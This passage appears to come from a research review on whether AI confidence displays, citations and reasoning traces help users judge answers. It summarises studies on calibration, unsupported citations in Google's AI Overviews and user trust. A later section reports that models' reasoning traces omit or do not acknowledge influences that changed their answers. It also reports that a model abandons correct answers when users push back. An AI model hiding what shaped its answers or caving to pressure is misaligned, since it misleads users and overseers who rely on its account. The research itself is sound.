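where the bracket equals 1 if the answer contradicts the sentence and 0 if it does not. If three of ten further answers give the tenant a different number of days, the score is 0.7. Another model judges what counts as a contradiction, so "thirty" does not count against "30". The method costs K extra runs, and it measures consistency only. A model that gives the neighbouring jurisdiction's rule every time scores 1.0 on a wrong answer.

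Developers can correct raw scores against a record of past answers. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks doubtful passages in long answers. It corrects its scores with a small statistical model trained on 7,059 words, sentences and passages, which another AI had labelled as supported or unsupported using web search. If passages with a raw score near 0.9 are supported only 65% of the time, such a model learns to output about 0.65. Errors in the labels carry over into the correction, which may also not hold for questions unlike those in the record.

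These methods can give different results for the same model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the confidence percentages that 20 models stated with their decisions, on a separate test, to keep or withdraw each answer. Models that separated right answers from wrong ones well on one test were no more likely to do so on the other. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its stated percentages separated right from wrong fairly well. The two tests used different questions, which may account for part of the mismatch.

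### How well the number separates right from wrong

Cacioli's main dataset covers 33 models, most of which answered about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUC ranged from 0.498, no better than chance, for Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as the imaginary badge's 0.80.

Discrimination also varied by subject, averaging 0.750 on applied and professional questions, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning such as mathematics. Difficulty does not simply explain this, since the models made the most mistakes on applied questions. In the most striking case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a respectable overall AUC of 0.712, but scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on science. Cacioli warns that the profiles of single models are mostly unreliable, because they changed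 substantially between random halves of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered only 981 questions, but the gap between its applied and science scores was still too large to be sampling noise. A user who had learned to trust its percentages on professional questions would have been misled by them on science.

*Beyond Calibration* found similar shifts when it asked two models from the first half of 2026 for their confidence after they had answered.

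| Model and questions | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

On logic puzzles, Claude's confidence was worse calibrated after it answered than before (an ECE of 0.47 against 0.34). The paper also tested both models in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the English questions largely preserved calibration, but it was much worse on 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local events, using regional news. The rules for ending a lease in one city are also local knowledge, although English-language sources may cover them better.

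The format of the question also affects calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave the older GPT-4o short factual questions, and it got 35% right with an ECE of 0.45. When it could choose from four options, it got 73% right and its ECE fell to 0.04. Much of the evidence on newer models, including Cacioli's, comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may overstate how reliable confidence scores would be in chat, where the model has no options to choose from.

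Some models give unreliable confidence scores even on multiple-choice questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time (lower scores are better). The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

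AUC can also improve because a model makes fewer confident errors or because it states lower confidence when it is wrong, and these changes affect users differently. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got confidently wrong. On the questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average stated confidence was 91. Users of the newer Gemma therefore see fewer errors but get no better warning from its stated confidence about those that remain. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in the second way, with average confidence falling from 89 to 81 on confident errors that persisted from one model to the next.

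Confident errors remain common in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six companies, found that the models stated a confidence of 80 or more on 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but only about 82% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence scores more widely.

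A model may state high confidence in an answer and still abandon it when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to back down when the user flatly contradicted it. A user who tests a confident answer by objecting to it may therefore lead the model to retract a correct one.

### Percentages, labels, colours and phrases

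A label is less precise than a percentage, since scores of 51 and 79 might both appear as "medium". Either can also mislead if it covers a whole answer. The tenant's answer, for example, could give the right number of days but the wrong way of counting them. Highlighting avoids this problem by attaching scores to individual sentences or words, but it makes the page busier.

A hedge reads most naturally, but it involves two translations, from the model's confidence to a phrase and from the phrase to the reader's belief. Liu and Cohan studied the first translation in 13 models on 11 datasets. They tested only whether each model used a phrase such as "perhaps" consistently, not whether its usage matched people's. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, estimated from repeated samples, across all the sentences in which the phrase appeared. If "perhaps" reliably accompanied a confidence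 of 0.6, a designer could at least explain this to users.

Within one dataset, each phrase corresponded to a fairly stable level of confidence. With GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on a different dataset. The averages for different phrases were also close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they typically varied by only 8% of their mean within a dataset, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

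Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, largely because sentences with no hedge kept their place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users can therefore learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but often little from which hedge the model chose. The models were told to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain, so the study does not show how they hedge unprompted. It also compares the phrases with the model's consistency rather than with whether its answers are true.

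Readers, by contrast, respond strongly to the choice of phrase. In the capital-cities experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on the AI 4% of the time when it wrote "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". With 25 people, one person's choice moves a figure by four points, so small differences aren't meaningful. But the overall range is very large, so a model that uses such phrases almost interchangeably can move a reader from doubt to reliance for no good reason.

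### How far a label sways people

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these displays in chat, and combines interviews, a survey and an experiment. It began with interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups showed confidence as a label ("high" or "low"), as a percentage (85% or 30%), as a label that expanded to give more detail, or in the wording of the answer itself.

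All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and several said that low confidence would prompt them to look further. They disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took 85% as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. These readings call for different actions. If 85% is a probability, about one such answer in seven is wrong and the tenant should check before posting the letter, but if it means that the system has already checked the answer, the tenant doesn't need to.

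Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels because the numbers seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system calculated them. Participants were also far more forgiving of a right answer with low confidence than of a wrong one with high confidence. One said a confident error would probably make him stop using AI.

The May 2025 survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%), money (72%) or everyday questions (59%). About 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. Most chatbots did not display confidence,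 so this is weak evidence about whether people would use a rating that was already on the screen.

The researchers showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong, including one that advised watering the snake plant every day. Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had a confidence label, a more prominent label in its own bubble, a percentage, icons showing sources, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. People studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating it.

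Participants who saw some form of confidence rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence label, which the researchers had assigned without regard to correctness, therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and even answers with low confidence scored above the midpoint. The percentage, which most interviewees had preferred, produced the lowest trust of any indicator, though the differences between indicators were slight.

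The next screen showed people whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust. The indicators can still be useful before then, because the tenant has to decide without knowing the result. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Overall, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues see this as a reason to keep confidence displays cautious. Part of the difference may reflect a higher starting point, because a confident display had made people more favourable to begin with.

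High and low confidence appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so nobody could have used the indicators to tell which answers were right. The experiment therefore measures how much confidence displays sway people, but not whether displays that tracked correctness would help them.

The experiment does suggest that valid confidence displays would need to sway people much more. A difference of 0.15 on a five-point scale is about 4% of the scale's length, whereas a user who fully used the badge in the earlier example would shift by 56 percentage points between "high" and "low" answers. The people in the experiment had no reason to react that strongly to an unfamiliar label on one answer with nothing at stake. They saw only a single screenshot, so the experiment cannot show whether they would learn to react more strongly to a display that had proved useful.

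### Hedges and marks that change what people check

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedged answers. Another saw half the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the third saw half hedged impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

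First-person hedging made people less confident in the AI, less likely to agree with it, and more likely to answer correctly than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedging had similar but weaker effects, none of them statistically significant.

The hedges were placed at random on right and wrong answers, so they gave users no information about which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation for the gain in accuracy is that the hedges made people look more closely and notice some of the errors. General suspicion cannot explain the gain, because when half the answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, people who reject right and wrong answers equally often lose as many correct answers as they gain. The hedges must therefore have had more effect on the wrong answers, and the study's exploratory analysis found that overreliance on wrong answers had fallen, though not to zero. A random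 hedge would be much less useful with a model that is right 95% of the time, because nearly all the extra scrutiny would go to correct answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues used similar questions to compare uncertainty displays at different levels of detail. Their 192 participants, all in the United States and screened for a university degree, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty display, and another quarter saw a bar with one verbalised score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram that linked the answer's central claim to the arguments for and against it, with a score on each. The fourth group saw the answer's words shaded in red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for greater uncertainty. The text of the answers was the same for everyone.

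| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, and there was no sign that it did so only for correct answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when a few words are dark red, the rest may look safe by comparison. Some participants used the marks to decide what to verify, while others called them "visual noise".

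The diagram of arguments left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported basing their answers on the AI more often. The researchers think that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. The single bar had neither effect, but people who saw either display became less confident in their own answers.

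None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The scores may have been too weak to help, since the researchers deliberately left their overconfidence uncorrected. The questions were also hard to check. One participant who described verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. So the checks that people skipped because of the diagram might not have helped them much. Checking would be more useful to a tenant who could find the answer on an official housing page.

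Better-targeted marks can help users check AI-written text more efficiently. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, 18 students each reviewed two long AI-written texts before passing them on to an imaginary teammate, and could check only five points in each. For one text, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system listed the most doubtful details by priority, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Both displays relied on the same statistical model, so they differed mainly in how they used its scores.

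Students used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error when they had the sentence labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements about the points they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could easily be chance in so small a group. The researchers also chose texts with a moderate number of errors, so there were always errors to find. In a text with one error or none, most of the checks would have to be wasted.

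### What a valid display would leave undone

Even a good score makes some wrong answers look safe. The badge showed "high" on 6 of the 20 wrong answers, and a user who takes "high" to mean "verified" will accept all 6. Some decisions need more certainty than any such display can give. A user who needs a 99% chance of being right before acting still has to check every answer that matters, because answers marked "high" are right only 92% of the time.

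Low scores on right answers cause underreliance, as when a user skips the 8 right answers that the badge marked "low". Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Scores can also be too low across a whole category of questions. *ConfidenceBench* included questions that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Strong models' confidence scores on these questions were about 25%, but their guesses were right considerably more often.

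People may also check only the answers that the display marks, which can save work and catch more errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong and that every check exposes any error. A user with no display who checks 50 answers at random finds 10 errors on average. With the badge, the user could check only the 22 "low" answers and find 14. Now suppose a weaker display flags 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives it an AUC of 0.60, about what GPT-5.4 achieved on trivia. Checking only the flagged answers then takes 24 checks, which find 8 errors and miss 12. The user does less work but misses more errors than with no display, and the weaker display can look identical to the badge.

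The students who used U-Lens noticed this risk themselves. Some said they read the unmarked text less carefully, and one said of a possible error there, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another sometimes checked the unmarked parts for problems the system might have missed.

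## Citations and source links

A user can check a citation by reading the linked page, but can't test a label such as "85% confident" on the spot. Suppose the number of days in the tenant's answer has a small numeral linking to the housing advice site. If the site gives the same notice period for the same city and kind of lease, the tenant has a good reason to post the letter. If the tenant never opens the link, the numeral is only as useful as statements with such numerals are accurate.

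### How a chat system attaches a citation

Many systems search before answering. The program turns the question into search queries and adds passages from the pages it finds to the conversation. The model then writes its answer from these passages, noting which passage goes with which statement. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, work broadly this way. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that a version of Google's Gemini model writes them together with Google's ranking system, and that every claim is meant to be traceable to a page. The system that Łajewska and Balog (2026) used in *Trust Me on This* extracts short facts from the passages and builds the answer from them. Searching first helps, but the model can still fill a gap from its training and attach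 a citation number to what it adds.

Other systems write the answer first and then look for support. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a simple one for an experiment. They cut ChatGPT's answer to three sentences, searched Google for those sentences, and attached either the top result or the top five. The system did not check whether the pages supported the answer. A more careful version could compare each claim with each page, but it would still look for pages that agree with what the model had already written.

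Users cannot tell which method produced the citation number they see, and outside researchers often can't either. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) suspect that AI Overviews may sometimes add citations after writing the text, but they could not test this.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A cited page may not exist, because a model that writes a reference from memory can invent a plausible title or address. This seems to be getting rarer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which had three models answer unsolved questions in biomedical research, found that almost all their citations led to something real. The exception was GLM-5.1, which mostly invented registration numbers for clinical trials.

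A citation can link to a real page that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* used an AI judge to compare 4,649 real citations with the claims beside them. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. A second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%. In an example from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

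The source may be weak, for example because it is out of date or another model wrote it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined the pages that generative search engines rely on. Their detector classed about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. The figure is rough because they used only one detector. If a cited page repeats another model's mistake, its agreement with the answer is little evidence that the answer is correct.

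Finally, the cited page may support a claim that doesn't answer the question. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report that, while preparing an experiment, they asked Google about government policy to fight inflation. Its AI suggested higher spending and lower taxes, citing an article about how governments fight deflation, the opposite problem. The tenant would face this kind of failure if the cited page correctly stated the rule for a neighbouring city. A program that checked only whether the page supported the sentence would not detect this error.

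### What the newest audits found

The two largest recent audits examined Google's AI Overviews, and their results differ widely. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews. An AI model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. By the model's assessment, the pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when according to the source it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

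In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews with 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. They used a small AI classifier to check the 12,175 statements that cited readable pages, and it rated 47.1% as supported by those pages. The classifier was stricter than human checkers on a sample of 100, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated the true figure at 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all the statements in the Overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

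Several differences could explain the gap. Half of the trending searches were about sport, while the health questions were long and often complicated. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview backed it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages attached to that statement. A tenant who opens the link beside the number of days is doing something closer to the second check. An earlier 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, which the survey summarises, found full support for 51.5% of sentences in four AI search engines. The methods differ too much to show whether citations have improved since then.

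These figures measure whether the page supports the claim, but it matters more to a user judging reliability whether answers with citations are right more often. Agnoli and colleagues also tested this, using GPT-4.1 to grade the Overviews against the physicians' marking schemes. The share of supported statements in an Overview was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness (rank correlation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

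This is the most direct evidence on whether citations are a valid cue, and it suggests that their validity is close to zero. However, the grades apply to whole Overviews, and most of the lost points were for omissions, so a single supported statement could still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one. Errors by the two AI graders would also hide a modest relationship, and on shorter questions the correlation rose slightly, to 0.06. But a user who only noticed whether an answer had citation numerals would have learned nothing from them here. Citations were also missing more often where they might matter most, with 17.6% of Overviews on the highest-risk questions citing nothing, compared with 6.4% on the lowest-risk ones.

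Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, but that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim it was cited for. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual health pages instead of whole websites and found the cited pages slightly worse than the ordinary results.

### A sign and a test

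A citation is a signifier from which people infer that the system looked something up. Its link also lets them test the claim, through what Gaver calls sequential affordances, where one action reveals the next. Pointing at the numeral shows the site's address, and clicking it opens the page. The user can then search the page for the sentence about notice periods and check whether the city and the number match.

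The sequence works only if each step leads to the next. Gaver compared two scroll bars. On the Macintosh, users could grab the scroll box, and when it moved they discovered they could drag it. In the Smalltalk programming system, there was nothing to grab. Users had to move the cursor over the bar until it became an arrow and then press a mouse button, and no earlier action led them to do this. *Synthetic Sources?* notes that some AI search engines present citations that users can't click, which stops the sequence at the start. A link to the top of a sixty-page housing guide stops it later, because the reader still has to find the relevant sentence.

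Opening a cited link shows the user what is on the page, but does not by itself establish whether the model's claim is true. The page may be wrong, or it may not mention a claim that is true. Links help users most when the page is authoritative and addresses the same question.

A numbered citation can make an unsupported claim look reliable, because the number looks the same whether or not the linked page supports the claim. If the number alone reassures users, they have less reason to open the link and check.

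### What happens when people see a citation

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect trust in a chatbot's answers. Each of 303 people asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. Some of those who saw citations got random links, taken from searches on other participants' questions. The citations appeared as numerals, and hovering over one showed the web address.

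Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, but in its regression they raised it by only about 0.13 points, compared with 0.39 for valid citations. The two kinds looked identical unless a user hovered over them. People hovered on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, so each check would have had to lower trust by nearly three points to produce that gap. Some of the gap probably reflects chance differences between the groups.

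Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. People who checked random citations rated the answers 7.55 on average and trusted them no more than answers without citations. Looking at the address was apparently enough to remove the trust that a random citation added, although people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. Finding a random citation didn't make people trust the chatbot's later answers less.

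Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group saw the plain answers, and each of the other five saw them with one change. Participants rated their trust and their willingness to share the text with a friend on seven-point scales. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those for the plain answers.

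| What the group saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Text presented as an ordinary search result, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Clickable reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Percentage of users who found the information helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Reference links raised trust significantly, but by only about 1.5% of the scale's length. Presenting the text as an ordinary search result clearly affected sharing, but its effect on trust was doubtful. Explanations made no significant difference. The helpfulness figures had almost no effect on average because half were high (65% to 95%) and half low (5% to 35%). Low figures reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones.

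In the group with reference links, some answers had one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. These answers scored only 0.02 points lower for trust, a difference that chance could explain, and neither kind of bad link had a detectable effect. People with reference links spent about six seconds longer on each question than people with the plain answer, but showed no sign of noticing the bad links. Since most of the links in each answer still worked, the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link failed.

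The highlighting was also a source cue. Green meant that Google had found similar content online, and orange meant that it had found different content or none. The researchers placed the colours accordingly, so the highlighting gave real information about support. Trust still fell, and it was a further 0.34 points lower when only orange appeared. Li and Aral conclude that revealing the AI's certainty lowers trust whether that certainty is high or low, but no group saw only green, so they did not test high certainty by itself. Because people rated each text as a whole, the experiment also could not detect whether they trusted the green statements more and the orange ones less, which would be an improvement.

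Both experiments show that citations can increase users' trust in an answer even when no one reads them. Neither experiment compared trust in correct answers with trust in incorrect ones, so they cannot show whether citations help users tell which answers are correct.

### Sources under right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared AI answers that came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones.

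The last column of the table shows the AUC, calculated from the two percentages as in the earlier badge example.

| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.445 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.477 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.526 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.515 |

When people saw only the answer, they did worse than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a useful cue should, but improved their performance only from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

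Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong, but most wrong answers had consistent explanations. Because there were only three contradictory explanations, the result may partly reflect the particular questions.

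The sources helped most when people opened them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not click. When Theta was right, 81.7% of those who clicked answered correctly, compared with 74.8% of those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because those who clicked were more careful in general. When Theta was wrong, about five in eight people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer.

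These conditions favoured sources. All the pages were real and relevant, and they tended to contain accurate information even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader could find the contradiction. Half the answers were wrong, which made checking unusually worthwhile. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have answered about 77% of the questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. In that case, a designer who left out the explanations would get fewer accepted errors but also fewer correct answers.

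### How often people open the links

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people clicked in only 26% of the cases where they could. The rate was 64% in an earlier part of the same study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT with a researcher present. Experiments on difficult questions can produce quite high rates even without an observer. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, the rate was 56% among people who saw no uncertainty display.

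People probably check sources much less in ordinary use. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis that found Google users rarely check an AI summary against its sources. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks on the ordinary results below them by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by a third, but did not make users more satisfied.

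Not clicking a citation can be reasonable, because many searches are about a match score or a film's release date, where an error does little harm. But because people click so rarely, the chance to check a claim improves only a small share of their judgements. The rest can be influenced only by the citation's presence, which Agnoli and colleagues found to be unrelated to the quality of the answer.

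### Putting the passage beside the claim

Designers can shorten the sequence by linking directly to the relevant passage or showing it in the answer. Google's links often include a text fragment, an addition to the web address that tells the browser which passage to jump to and highlight. Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the forum site Reddit, quotes comments in its answers and links each quotation to the original. As *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) points out, the text around the quotations also combines and extends what people wrote, so an accurate quotation can appear next to a claim that no comment supports.

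Łajewska and Balog tested designs of this kind with 21 online workers, who compared pairs of answers and said which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, and the other drew on weaker passages or only on the model's memory. The workers saw each pair first on its own and then with one of three additions, depending on the question: a list of supporting passages, passages linked to individual statements, or a note on what the answer left out.

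The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the added information and in 165 with it. Links from individual statements to passages moved 27 of 100 choices from the worse answer to the better one, compared with 23 for lists of passages and 19 for notes on coverage. Some workers ignored sources on matters of opinion, and others preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical.

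This effect is much larger than the one a bare numeral produced in the other experiments, but the comparison was easier because workers saw a good and a bad answer side by side. The bad answers based on memory also carried a plain statement that the system could not trace them to any source, and every such statement was true. A deployed system would have to identify its own unsupported claims, and the audits suggest current systems often fail to do this. The experiment also compared better-sourced answers with worse-sourced ones, and did not test whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

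Showing the passage should still help more with invented quotations and unsupported claims than with weak sources. If the program copies the words directly from the page instead of having the model write them, the model cannot invent the quotation, and a reader can see without clicking whether it supports the claim. But a wrong page can also contain a clear and relevant sentence. The tenant might take "Tenants must give 30 days' notice" as confirmation if the system leaves out the heading above it, which names the neighbouring city.

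## Visible reasoning and explanations

Suppose the 30 days in the tenant's answer comes from the rules of Northfield, a neighbouring city. A quotation without its heading would hide the mistake, but the text the model wrote while working towards the answer might include the line "the flat is in Northfield, so the tenant must give 30 days". The tenant knows no housing law but knows that the flat is not in Northfield. The best case for showing a model's reasoning is that it can expose a faulty step the reader can correct, even if the reader could never have worked out the answer alone.

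### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

A raw reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before it answers. The model continues from this text, so the trace can change the answer. Traces are often long and untidy. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions. It also describes how traces from DeepSeek-R1 restate the question, reach a first answer and then reconsider it with phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check that again".

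A reasoning summary is a shorter, tidier account of the trace, usually also written by a model. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it can justify the answer but cannot have influenced it.

Most users see summaries of a model's reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed what seemed to be summaries in place of raw traces, though some of these texts might really be post-hoc explanations. ChatGPT typically puts its version in a drop-down that the user can open (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, *Explaining Too Much?*, 2026). DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few models that reveal the complete trace. As of December, these descriptions are at least six months old, and the displays may have changed.

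*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared how people rated raw reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries and post-hoc explanations. People found the raw traces the least predictable and comprehensible, and the most mentally demanding to read. They also rated them the least faithful, although only the raw traces had played any part in producing an answer.

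### What has to be true for a faulty step to help

Readers can use a model's visible reasoning to catch a wrong answer only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached the answer and they can spot the error in it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning trace reflects how it reaches its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted snippets of reasoning into the traces of three leading models, which processed them like their own text. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models generally did not mention this influence when asked about it.

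Traces also omit things that shaped the answer. Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions and examining cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Claude's rate was lower on harder questions. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

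A reader doesn't need a faithful account of how the model reached its answer if the text gives every step needed to establish that answer, as a worked sum does, and the reader can check each step. The tenant's 30 days can't be checked this way because the number depends on a law, and the reader can't confirm from the text what that law says. The trace can show that the model assumed the wrong city, but the number could still be wrong even if the city is right.

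*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested ten models on mathematics and science questions and found that, among traces for the same question, shorter ones and those with less re-checking more often led to the right answer. Readers may still judge a trace by its appearance, and a long one with many second thoughts can look thorough. A user who sees only one trace can't compare it with others, and a summary may hide the re-checking.

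### Which faults readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning to find out which ones people spot. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

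| Reasoning | People who said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
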